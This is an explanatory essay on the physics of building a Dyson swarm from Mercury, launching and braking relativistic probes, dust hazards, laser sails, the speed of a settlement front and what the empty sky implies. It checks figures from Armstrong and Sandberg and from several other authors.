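Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four years. The simple sum comes close to this partly by luck, because it treats each five years' material as one batch and starts all the resulting collectors together, even those made from material that left Mercury on the last day. If every kilogram has to wait a full five years, the planet lasts about 35 years and the final collectors start work five years later. That version includes a saving of about half a year because Mercury's gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. Armstrong and Sandberg don't print the equations behind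 their curve, so the remaining difference is hard to explain. By their own assumption, the last material would also need up to five years beyond their 31 to become collectors.

The length of the cycle matters much more than these details. Here is the simple sum again with other cycle times:

| Length of cycle | Growth per cycle | Cycles needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 135-fold | 8 | 8 years |
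| 5 years | 670-fold | 6 | 30 years |
| 20 years | 2,700-fold | 5 | 100 years |

Using 1 per cent of the power for lifting instead of 10 per cent would lengthen the five-year case from 30 years to about 45. The length of the cycle is a physical example of Ord's generation time.

In a 2018 talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong said his main assumption was that the collectors can power the making of more collectors. He thought a real project would take 15 years or less. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for such swarms around other stars, suggests that building one would probably take much longer than 1,000 years. It compares the task to building cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took between 100 and 1,000 years. The comparison is poor because a partly built cathedral can't help to build the rest, as the collectors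 would in Armstrong's project.

### Automation from the first day

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task people can do. Their calculation starts with the panels, mines, launchers and factories already working on Mercury without anyone to repair them. A delay before such machines exist would lengthen the total time by the same amount, but wouldn't slow the growth that follows.

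Getting the first machines to Mercury would be a large project. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the first square kilometre of panels alone would weigh 3,900 tonnes, more than the whole world launched in 2025. Mercury is also hard to reach. A spacecraft must brake hard to enter orbit there, and it has to land entirely on its engines because there is almost no air to slow it (*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, 2021). The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo left Earth in October 2018 on a fuel-saving route and is due to arrive in November 2026. A direct flight takes three and a half months but needs far more fuel. Armstrong guessed that the world could set up the first square kilometre in about 15 years if everyone wanted to.

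After that, the factories could import almost nothing. Thirty years of daily Starship flights would deliver about one gram of imports for every 300 million tonnes of collectors. So the machines on Mercury would have to make their own chips, bearings and seals, which no single factory on Earth can do.

The energy budget leaves out much of this equipment. It allows about 180 MJ for each kilogram of collector, which a collector would recover in less than three days. That is more than enough to make a steel mirror, but it doesn't cover building chip factories or mines. The five-year wait is a rough substitute for the time needed to build them, and nobody has worked out whether it is long enough.

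### Heat on Mercury

Cooling may be the most serious problem with the 31-year schedule. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Suppose the launchers are 90 per cent efficient and leave an extra tenth of that energy on the planet as heat. If nearly all the material leaves in four years, the surface has to radiate 1.4 × 10²¹ watts. It would have to be at about 4,000°C, hotter than boiling iron. At a more manageable 700°C, the same heat would take about 1,500 years to escape.

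Machines could get around this limit by launching the material hot and letting it cool in space, where most of the processing would have to happen anyway. Each kilogram's share of the wasted heat is about half a megajoule, enough to warm it by several hundred degrees. Lighter collectors would help more. If they weighed 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's plastic films, the swarm would need only 2.5 per cent of Mercury, and a surface at 700°C could shed the heat in about 60 years. However, ordinary plastic wouldn't survive so close to the Sun.

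Mercury's core is another source of heat. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool it, but suggest that its heat could power some of the work. Most of the planet's iron is in the core, so the first collectors would need other materials, such as silicon, magnesium and aluminium. Miners might never have to reach the core, because the rocky outer layers make up about 30 per cent of the planet, and half of that would supply 1.2 kilograms for every square metre of the swarm. This should be plenty for thin mirrors on a light frame. Armstrong thinks people would more likely use large asteroids than Mercury. Half of Ceres, the largest, would supply only 11 grams per square metre, so the collectors would have to be little more than foil.

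The swarm would also have to cool itself. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the machines could only radiate it. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would settle at about 360°C on its outer surface. An engine that rejects heat at that temperature can turn a third of the energy into work if its hot side is above about 680°C, so the assumed efficiency is reasonable. Ordinary computers would have to be much farther from the Sun to stay cool enough.

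### Collisions between collectors

Armstrong and Sandberg think collectors could avoid one another with careful coordination and small course corrections. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates what would happen if the steering failed. In a swarm with random orbits, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly

orbital period / (2π × share of the sky that the swarm covers).

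In a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the first collisions between collectors would come after about two months. The debris would then smash other collectors, and this chain reaction could destroy the swarm in a few days. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, the first collisions would come after about two weeks.

Builders could prevent collisions by arranging the collectors in belts that don't cross, rather than in random orbits. Lacki finds that orderly orbits would also make any collisions gentler. But over millions of years, the planets' gravity would make the orbits cross. Sunlight also pushes on the collectors, and thin mirrors drift the most. Lacki concludes that without active upkeep, most swarms would not last long by cosmic standards.

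This is a problem of reliability more than of construction time. From its first weeks, a swarm of billions of mirrors would need some way to catch the ones that stopped responding. It would also need a gap in line with the Earth, because a complete swarm inside our orbit would replace daylight with infrared heat.

A partial swarm would avoid much of this trouble. A swarm covering 1 per cent of the sky would intercept 190 billion times as much power as people use now. At Mercury's distance, each collector would collide with another about once every four years, even if the orbits were random. In the five-year version of the simple sum, the swarm would reach that size only about three and a half years before it was complete.

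## Whether a probe can travel near the speed of light and stop

A swarm of collectors could power many launches, but a probe also has to survive the trip and stop when it arrives. Stopping is harder than launching because the launch machinery is by then light-years away.

### The energy of motion

An object with mass m and speed v has an energy of motion of

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ (gamma) = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²).

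The last column compares this energy with the roughly 20 TW that people use today:

| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Time the world takes to use that much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 12 minutes |
| 0.8c | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ joules | 50 minutes |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 7.6 hours |

Going from 0.8c to 0.99c adds less than a quarter to the speed but multiplies the energy by nine.

A 35-tonne probe at 0.5c would have as much energy as the world uses in nine months. If the launcher wasted half its energy, one such launch a year would take 31 TW, about one and a half times present energy use. An industry could therefore send a few probes of this size long before it finished a swarm.

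### Launchers instead of fuel

A rocket has to accelerate the fuel it will burn later as well as its payload. Near the speed of light, Tsiolkovsky's equation becomes

starting mass / final mass = e^(artanh(v/c) × c/u),

where v is the change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. The function artanh (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) is 0.55 at 0.5c, 1.10 at 0.8c and 2.65 at 0.99c, and it becomes infinite at the speed of light.

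Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a fission rocket could expel exhaust at 0.04c. To change its speed by 0.5c, such a rocket must start out about a million times heavier than it ends up. Stopping a 30-gram payload would then take a 31-tonne rocket. If the rocket also had to launch itself, it would need to be another million times heavier, or 32 million tonnes. A launcher that stays at home avoids this second increase in mass.

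They propose coilguns, in which a long row of electromagnets pulls the probe forward without touching it. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg rules out railguns. A railgun's projectile slides along metal rails, which wear away, and existing railguns reach only a few kilometres a second. Coilguns with superconducting magnets could in theory turn nearly all their electricity into motion, and the two researchers assume they would convert half.

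The launcher would be enormous, because its length is the probe's kinetic energy per kilogram divided by its acceleration. At 1,000 times the Earth's gravity, reaching 0.5c would take a launcher as long as Saturn's distance from the Sun. Reaching 0.8c would take one slightly longer than Pluto's average distance, and reaching 0.99c would take nine times the length needed for 0.8c. Electronics in guided artillery shells survive more than 10,000 times the Earth's gravity, and a probe that could withstand 10,000 would need a launcher only a tenth as long.

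### Braking with a rocket

The mass of a braking rocket depends mainly on its exhaust speed. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how much a probe must weigh at launch to stop a 30-gram payload:

| Speed before braking | Fission (exhaust at 0.04c) | Fusion (0.084c) | Antimatter (0.57c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 31 tonnes | 20 kg | 0.08 kg |
| 0.8c | 32 million tonnes | 14 tonnes | 0.2 kg |
| 0.99c | 500 times the Earth's mass | 1.3 billion tonnes | 3.2 kg |

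"Eternity in Six Hours" uses one speed for each fuel and rounds the probe's mass up to 35 tonnes with fission at 0.5c, 15 tonnes with fusion at 0.8c and 5 kilograms with antimatter at 0.99c.

The fission probe is the only one that uses a reaction people already control in power stations, but its mass of 31 tonnes depends on the very optimistic assumption that the rocket gets 90 per cent of the energy in its uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg say this may be their least conservative assumption, and that current reactor designs could reach a little over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes.

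The reactor would also stop working long before the probe had shrunk to 30 grams, because even under ideal conditions a chain reaction needs most of a kilogram of uranium-235. If the final mass were one kilogram, the probe would have to weigh about 1,000 tonnes at launch.

Fusion and antimatter avoid this problem, but nobody has flown a fusion engine. The antimatter probe would carry a kilogram or more of antimatter, but all the antimatter physicists have ever made weighs less than a millionth of a gram.

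### Magnetic sails

A probe could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail to push against the gas at its destination. The sail is a loop of superconducting wire whose field deflects charged particles, and each deflected particle slows the probe slightly. Sandberg cites a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin which implies that a sail could slow a probe from 0.99c to the speed of an ordinary spacecraft in about two centuries.

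The momentum of the gas gives a rough idea of how large the sail must be. To slow the probe from 0.99c to 0.5c, the sail must catch gas weighing about as much as the probe. Each later halving of speed takes gas weighing about 70 per cent as much as the probe. Near the Sun, space contains roughly one atom in every 10 cubic centimetres, so a field 28 kilometres wide would meet about a tonne of gas per light-year. That would be enough for a one-tonne probe if the field caught every atom.

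If a magnetic sail's field stays the same size, the probe travels the same distance each time its speed halves, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before. The sail therefore works best at high speed, and the probe needs a small engine for the final approach. Two centuries of braking would hardly matter on a trip between galaxies. But a probe that needed that long to stop from 0.99c would overshoot Proxima Centauri, so a short trip would require a lower speed or a much larger sail.

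### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg named their paper after the energy needed to send fusion probes to every galaxy within reach:

1. A 15-tonne probe at 0.8c has 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules of energy.
2. Two probes for each of about 760 million galaxies makes 1.5 billion probes, with 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules between them.
3. The swarm turns a third of its sunlight into useful power, and the launcher wastes half of that. The Sun must therefore supply six times as much, or 8.2 × 10³⁰ joules.
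4. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so this takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

Their other designs take less time, but a heavier payload changes all the results. The last column assumes a payload of 500 tonnes, the weight of Freitas's self-copying factory.

| Probe with a 30-gram payload | Number launched | Sun's output needed | With a 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 35 tonnes, 0.5c | 230 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
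| Fusion, 15 tonnes, 0.8c | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter, 5 kg, 0.99c | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
| No rocket, 1 kg, 0.99c | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 750 years |

The probes without rockets would go to galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe could remove most of their speed on the way. The paper gives the energy of one of these 1-kilogram probes as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, ten times the correct figure of 5.47 × 10¹⁷. The paper's total uses the correct figure, so the 24-minute figure is right.

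The antimatter row assumes that making the fuel wastes no more than half the energy, whereas today's particle accelerators waste nearly all of it.

The six hours is a measure of the energy needed for the launches, not of how long they would take. Launching 1.5 billion probes in six hours would require about 70,000 launches a second, and each probe would spend 11 hours in a launcher that accelerated it at 1,000 times Earth's gravity.

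### A grain of dust as strong as a grenade

The probes in this calculation have no shields. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each can survive an impact of 800,000 joules, about the energy of a grenade, and repair itself. At 0.99c, a dust grain a hundredth of a millimetre across delivers that much energy.

Suppose a probe with a frontal area A travels a distance d through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume. It will hit dAρ of them on average, and its chance of hitting none is e^(−dAρ). For one probe to arrive, on average, the number of launches must be

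R = e^(dAρ).

At 0.99c, the farthest reachable galaxy is 4.09 billion parsecs (13 billion light-years) away. The paper's text has "megaParsecs" here, a misprint for gigaparsecs. For a probe with a frontal area of 1 square centimetre and the paper's estimate of 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre, R is 34. The paper gives 30.7, probably because of rounding, and allows 40 probes per galaxy.

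A probe with a front of only 1 square centimetre would have to be very long. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram probe would be 50 metres long. The 35-tonne fission probe would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. Sandberg points out that a long enough probe would also be hit from the side.

With a front of 100 square centimetres, the antimatter probe could be half a metre long, but the exponent would be 100 times larger. The table shows how many probes each design would then need to reach its farthest galaxy. Slower designs need fewer probes because only larger grains, which are rarer, can destroy them.

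| Speed | Launches per arrival, 1 cm² front | Launches per arrival, 100 cm² front |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.05 | 130 |
| 0.8c | 1.4 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 0.99c | 31 | 10¹⁴⁹ |

The last number is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so sending spare probes can't replace a shield at 0.99c, though it can at 0.5c.

### Dust inside the Galaxy

Travel between stars is more dangerous per light-year than travel between galaxies, because most dust lies inside galaxies. Sandberg estimates it can be a few million times denser there, which would cut a probe's reach to about a thousand parsecs. The dust near the Sun may be denser still. *A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"* (2010) uses a measured density of 6.2 × 10⁻²⁴ kilograms per cubic metre. That is 620 million times the density Armstrong and Sandberg assume between galaxies, although their figure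 counts only the larger grains.

Here is how far an unshielded probe at 0.99c could go with a 37 per cent chance of survival, if the mix of grain sizes were the same everywhere:

| Region | 1 cm² front | 100 cm² front |
|---|---|---|
| Between galaxies | 3.9 billion light-years | 39 million light-years |
| Inside a galaxy, by Sandberg's estimate | 3,300 light-years | 33 light-years |
| Near the Sun, from the measured density | 6 light-years | 0.06 light-years |

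The last two rows differ so much because we know little about large grains. Sandberg says nobody has measured how common the dangerous sizes are, and he calls this one of the most important questions for probe design. Even with the worse estimate, about 24 unshielded probes with 100-square-centimetre fronts would be enough for one to reach Proxima at 0.5c, but at 0.99c it would take more than 10²⁹.

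A shield has to withstand constant erosion from small grains as well as rare large impacts. According to the 2010 comment, dust would wear away about 5 kilograms of shield per square metre over six light-years at 0.1c. If erosion rises in proportion to impact energy, the loss at 0.5c would be 150 kilograms per square metre, or only 1.5 kilograms for a front of 100 square centimetres. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) found that dust could remove about half a millimetre from the surface of a needle-shaped craft heading at 0.2c for Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima.

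These calculations lack experimental support. The physicist Philip Lubin's *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016) notes that no machine can accelerate dust grains to such speeds for testing. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) says that no theory describes what happens when a grain hits a solid target that fast.

### Millidge's armoured probe

In a 2026 blog post, Beren Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, proposes a much heavier probe that would detect dust ahead with radar and lasers. It would steer around large clumps and use its lasers to vaporise and electrically charge smaller ones. A magnetic field would then push the charged particles aside, and a long solid shield would absorb whatever gets through.

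| | Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe | Millidge's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 30 grams | 1 tonne |
| Shielding and related systems | None | 10 to 50 tonnes |
| Launch mass | 15 tonnes | About 50 tonnes |
| Speed | 0.8c | 0.9c |
| Main brake | Rocket | Magnetic sail |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 100 to 1,000 |

Millidge considers launching up to a trillion of these probes. With the energy losses Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the launches would use about three years of the Sun's output, compared with six hours in their own estimate. His much more cautious design therefore hardly changes their conclusion that a finished swarm would have enough energy.

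Millidge doesn't derive the weight of the shielding, but we can check it roughly using the erosion rate above. At 0.9c, a shield would lose about 1.3 tonnes per square metre every six light-years near the Sun. Sandberg gives a scale height of about 400 light-years for the Galaxy's main layer of dust. Crossing that distance at the density near the Sun would erode 86 tonnes per square metre, while ten billion light-years of the emptier space beyond the Galaxy would remove only about three. Millidge wants a front of less than one square metre, so 50 tonnes is the right order of magnitude, and most of it would wear away before the probe left the Galaxy. He suggests clearing a path with lasers or, later, launching from stations outside the Galaxy.

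Millidge says the rocket equation rules out ordinary rockets as the main brake. A fusion rocket would need 38 million tonnes to stop a one-tonne payload from 0.9c. An antimatter rocket would need only about 13 tonnes, if anyone could make the fuel. Millidge instead proposes braking with a magnetic field, kilometres to tens of kilometres across, that would start slowing the probe hundreds or thousands of light-years before it reached the target galaxy.

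His probe also has to stay in working order for billions of years. He expects it to carry raw material and make its own spare parts. This would be much easier on a journey of a few decades to a nearby star.

### Laser sails in 2026

Lasers could replace the coilgun. They are the only method of reaching a large fraction of light speed for which engineers have begun to test components. A laser on or near the Earth shines on a reflective sail, and the light pushes the sail as it bounces off.

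Millidge says pushing a sail with light becomes much less efficient at high speed, because the light reaches the sail with a longer wavelength and less energy. The push does weaken, to a ninth of its original strength at 0.8c, but the energy that the reflected light loses goes into the sail's motion. A perfect mirror would convert 42 per cent of the light energy that hit it into kinetic energy by the time it reached 0.5c, and 93 per cent by 0.99c. The greater difficulty is keeping a narrow beam on a sail that is already billions of kilometres away. *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports a 2026 analysis by Chao Shen and Jiaze Li, which also finds that light itself exerts a drag on fast sails.

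The best-known project is Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. It planned to send craft weighing a few grams past Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. A hundred million small lasers on the ground would combine into one 100-gigawatt beam and push each craft's sail for ten minutes. The craft would have no way to slow down, and at 0.2c they would cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun in 42 minutes.

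Starshot is on hold, and nobody is currently building the system. Its director, Pete Worden, confirmed the pause in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, where Lubin estimates that the project spent about $4.5 million. James Benford, who led the sail team, calls that figure absurd in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) and estimates $25 million. He says that Starshot paused in 2024 to restructure and seek wider support, and that its first phase achieved its aim of looking for fatal flaws. He adds that the results are still at the concept stage and need experiments to confirm them.

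The laser is the largest obstacle. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, Benford puts the planned array about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art in size and power. According to Scientific American, researchers have combined tens of lasers in a laboratory, and the current price is about $100 per watt. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. The project would need a price of one to five cents per watt.

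Research on sails has made more progress. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a reflective sheet 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick, with more than a billion tiny features that control how it reflects light. In *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, 2026), some of the same researchers at Delft University of Technology hung a smaller piece, two millimetres wide, from thin tethers and used a powerful laser to push it 1.75 micrometres in about 50 millionths of a second. Earlier experiments had moved such thin mirrors only about a ten-thousandth as far.

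The beam had about 3 per cent of the intensity Starshot would need. Within milliseconds, heat was bending the mirror more than the light was pushing it, and a temperature difference of about 8°C was enough to buckle it. Air helped cool the mirror during the test, so buckling would probably be worse in space. Norder and colleagues calculate that a larger sail of this kind could carry one gram at 90 kilometres a second after five minutes in a 48-megawatt beam. It would reach Mars in 29 days but take 14,000 years to reach Proxima.

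In December 2025, engineers at Cornell University tested another part of the system by releasing small sails from the International Space Station, without using a laser to push them. *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports that these were the first spacecraft of their size to send complete data packets to the ground.

### The 30-gram factory

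The payload is the part furthest from anything people have built. Small versions of the other main parts exist, such as laser-driven mirrors, electromagnetic launchers, superconducting magnets and fission reactors. But no machine has made a complete copy of itself from raw rock, and Armstrong and Sandberg's payload would have to do so starting at 30 grams, including its AI and arms.

They base this weight on living things. An acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into an oak tree, which they describe as a solar-powered factory for making more acorns. The probe's stored information would add little weight, since a gram of DNA can in theory hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits, more than a third of an estimate they cite for all the world's data. An acorn, however, gets water, air and soil, while the probe would have to start on an asteroid.

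The AI alone might weigh far more than 30 grams. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimated that a computer as powerful as a human brain would weigh 40 tonnes with the technology of about 2050. Solar panels, radiators and other equipment would bring the payload to 260 tonnes. Hein assumed that a brain performs 10²⁰ operations a second. With Binder's figure of 10¹⁵, the same calculation gives a payload of 2.6 kilograms. A probe could also arrive with a simpler AI and build a larger computer on site.

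The payload's weight determines whether expansion has to wait for a swarm. Using fission to stop a 500-tonne factory travelling at 0.5c would take a 580-million-tonne probe, and launching one a year would require about 26 million times as much power as people use now. If a light magnetic sail could do the braking instead, one launch a year would require only about 22 times as much power as people use now, which a growing industry could supply before it had built much in space.

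## How fast settlement would advance, and what the empty sky tells us

After a probe stops at another star, its payload has to build an industry there before it can launch more probes. The expansion front, the outer edge of the region a civilisation has reached, therefore moves more slowly than the probes, as in Tegmark's example.

### Hops and rebuilding

If a probe covers a distance d at speed v, and its payload needs a time b to build the next launcher, then

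front speed = d / (d/v + b).

At 0.9c, a hop of 10 light-years takes 11 years. If each hop is followed by 30 years of rebuilding, the front covers 10 light-years every 41 years, an average speed of 0.24c. Thirty years is about Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for taking Mercury apart, though a small payload would probably need longer because it would have to build the first solar panels itself. The last column uses 500 years, the time Freitas's probe would need to copy itself.

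| Length of hop | Travel time at 0.9c | Front speed, 30 years of rebuilding | Front speed, 500 years of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 11 years | 0.24c | 0.02c |
| 100 light-years | 111 years | 0.71c | 0.16c |
| 1,000 light-years | 1,111 years | 0.88c | 0.62c |
| 10,000 light-years | 11,111 years | 0.90c | 0.86c |

Faster probes hardly speed up settlement when the hops are short. With 10-light-year hops and 30 years of rebuilding after each one, the front would advance at only 0.25c even if the probes travelled at the speed of light. Probes travelling at 0.5c would need about an eighth of the energy of probes at 0.9c, and the front would still advance at 0.20c.

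Armstrong and Sandberg avoid most of the delay from rebuilding at each stop by sending many probes directly to distant targets. Apart from the risk of collisions, reaching a distant target takes no more energy than reaching a near one, because the probe coasts for longer. Crossing 100,000 light-years in 10-light-year hops would take 411,000 years, including 300,000 years of rebuilding, while a direct flight would take 111,000 years. They think two or three generations of probes could reach every accessible star, with the first going to other galaxies and the next spreading out from there.

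Dust may rule out long direct flights inside the Galaxy, but between galaxies, time spent rebuilding hardly slows the front. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) treat the front as moving at nearly the speed of the spacecraft. On a trip of 2.5 million light-years, the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, 10,000 years of rebuilding would slow a 0.9c front only to 0.897c.

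### The first ten years

Ten years after the first probe leaves, the expansion can't have affected anything more than ten light-years away, no matter how intelligent the AI is or how quickly it took off. The third row of the table uses a rough count from *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026).

| Time since departure | What lies within reach at light speed |
|---|---|
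| 1 year | The Solar System |
| 10 years | About a dozen stars |
| 100 years | About 10,000 star systems |
| 100,000 years | The whole disc of the Galaxy |
| 2.5 million years | The Andromeda galaxy |

A probe travelling at 0.9c would reach Proxima Centauri in 4.7 years, and news of its arrival would take another 4.2 years to get back. If it then took 30 years to rebuild the capacity to launch probes there, the first launch from Proxima would come about 35 years after the first launch from the Solar System. Forecasts of what AI will do within a few years can therefore cover only the Solar System and, at most, the nearest stars.

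Settlement also can't keep up with an industry that doubles every year. Even at light speed, the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t. That is 3 per cent a year after a century, about as fast as today's world economy grows, and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years.

### How many galaxies are within reach

Over billions of years, the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. Distant galaxies are moving away from us at an increasing rate, and light that leaves the Earth now will never catch most of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that we can still influence the "affectable universe". Its radius is 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are today, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. The share of observable galaxies that we could ever affect is therefore

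(16.5 / 46.4)³ = 4.5 per cent.

The affectable universe shrinks by about three galaxies a year. In about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with our own. These limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. The boundary exists only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains.

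Probes slower than light reach less. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far they could coast and how many bright galaxies they could reach:

| Launch speed | Farthest galaxy, by its distance today | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 0.8c | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
| 0.99c | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion |

Raising a probe's speed from 0.5c to 0.99c multiplies the number of galaxies it can reach by 36. If the distance it could reach were proportional to its speed, the number would rise only about eightfold. The rest of the gain arises because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, and faster probes lose less speed. By the time space has doubled in size, a probe launched at 0.5c has slowed to 0.28c, while one launched at 0.99c is still moving at 0.96c.

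Slow probes would therefore benefit from stopping to build new launchers. Olson and Ord assume that probes regain their original speed with each hop between galaxies. On that assumption, a settlement front moving at 0.5c could get half as far as light, about 8 billion light-years, and reach roughly eight times as many galaxies as probes that coast all the way.

### The Fermi paradox

If expansion is this easy, another civilization might already have done it. Intelligent life could have arisen elsewhere and spread widely by now, yet nobody has found any sign of it, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that even fairly slow ships could settle the Galaxy, which is about 10 billion years old, in 50 million to a billion years.

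Their own calculation makes the puzzle harder, because the visitors could also have come from other galaxies:

| When the probes left | Galaxies that could have reached us at 0.5c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 260,000 | 1.9 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 388 million |

Any explanation for the empty sky has to cover millions of galaxies, so it is no longer enough to suppose that life is common and our own galaxy happens to have no other civilisations. If civilisations destroy themselves, they must do so reliably before their first launch. If they choose to stay at home, every group that could launch a probe must make the same choice.

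However, the sky may look empty because life is extremely rare, rather than because of any limit on spacecraft. Olson and Ord think the rate at which civilisations like ours appear could plausibly lie anywhere within a range of 110 orders of magnitude. Armstrong and Sandberg's largest number, 388 million, increases the number of places where such a civilisation could have started by fewer than nine orders of magnitude. According to Ivliev, a paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord found that this kind of uncertainty makes it quite plausible that we are alone in the observable universe.

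Ivliev also reviews explanations in which other civilisations exist but have not settled everywhere. Geoffrey Landis proposed that some colonies stop expanding, which leaves unsettled pockets, and we might live in one. Sergey Popov suggested in 2026 that civilisations guided by rational AI might see no point in spreading across the Galaxy. Ivliev disagrees, because a few distant outposts would take few resources and help a civilisation survive a disaster. He expects civilisations to expand quietly, using small machines. A 10-kilogram probe at 0.01c would have only 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and such probes could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

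Ivliev infers from the lack of such machines nearby that no civilisation within reach of us ever got that far. This inference is weak because a 10-kilogram machine on an asteroid would be almost impossible to find with today's telescopes.

### Why fast expanders would be seen late

Large, conspicuous civilisations should be easier to rule out, but not if they expand at close to the speed of light. Their light reaches us only slightly before they do. For a civilisation that starts at a distance d, the warning time is

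d/v − d/c.

If settlement started a billion light-years away and we ignore the expansion of space, we would have a billion years of warning if it spread at 0.5c, 111 million years at 0.9c and 10 million years at 0.99c. Until light from the first settlements reached us, that part of the sky would look untouched.

The physicist S. Jay Olson turned this into a general model in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018). In the model, civilisations start at random and all spread at the same speed v, expressed as a fraction of the speed of light. Of those that started early enough and close enough for us to see them now, a share v³ would already have reached us. Since our galaxy is unsettled, any that we can see must belong to the remaining 1 − v³, which is 88 per cent at 0.5c but only 3 per cent at 0.99c.

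If a share h of the universe is already settled, the chance that we can see at least one of these civilisations is

1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

| Speed of expansion | Chance of seeing one if 10% of the universe is settled | Chance if 50% is settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 52% | 99% |
| 0.8c | 10% | 48% |
| 0.9c | 4% | 23% |
| 0.99c | 0.3% | 2% |

Civilisations expanding at 0.99c could therefore fill half the universe, and we would still probably see none. Olson calls this an "extragalactic Fermi paradox". An earlier paper of his, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), also notes that the model fits a universe with no such civilisations.

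Robin Hanson, whose work on economic eras supports a soft takeoff on Earth, thinks fast expanders probably exist. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that evolution had to pass several very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours. The chance of completing n such steps rises with the nth power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most stars live longer than the Sun, some thousands of times longer, so most civilisations should appear long after ours.

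They explain our early arrival with a deadline. If "loud" civilisations that expand quickly and visibly change what they settle will soon fill the universe, then a species like ours has to appear before they arrive or not at all. By their estimates:

- loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe;
- our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years;
- speeds below about a third of c are unlikely, because we would then see huge altered regions in the sky.

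The estimate of speed holds only if loud civilisations exist, and the evidence for that is indirect, since it rests on how early humans seem to have appeared. If planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for life, we are much less early. If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve and no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, humans would fall within roughly the earliest tenth of civilisations, which is not strong evidence for aliens. Hanson and colleagues also allow that settled regions might look only slightly different from the rest of the sky. In that case, slow expansion is possible, and astronomers could look for the regions' faint circular borders.

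### What the silence can show about speed

The empty sky is good evidence against civilisations that are common, conspicuous and slow. It is much weaker evidence about whether near-light travel is possible. We would expect an empty sky if such travel were impossible, if nobody had tried it, or if those who had were too fast for us to see coming.

Olson and Ord show how much the answer depends on a disputed principle of reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, and so favour theories in which many observers are in our situation. Slow expansion leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can arise. In their model, this multiplies the probability of each possible top speed v by 1/v³. Someone who began by thinking 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely would end up 99.9 per cent sure of 0.1c.

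A search of the sky can undo this, even if it finds nothing. Slow expanders should be visible in large numbers, so failing to find any counts against them. If astronomers would have noticed a share f of the visible civilisations, the factor becomes

1 / (v³ + f(1 − v³)).

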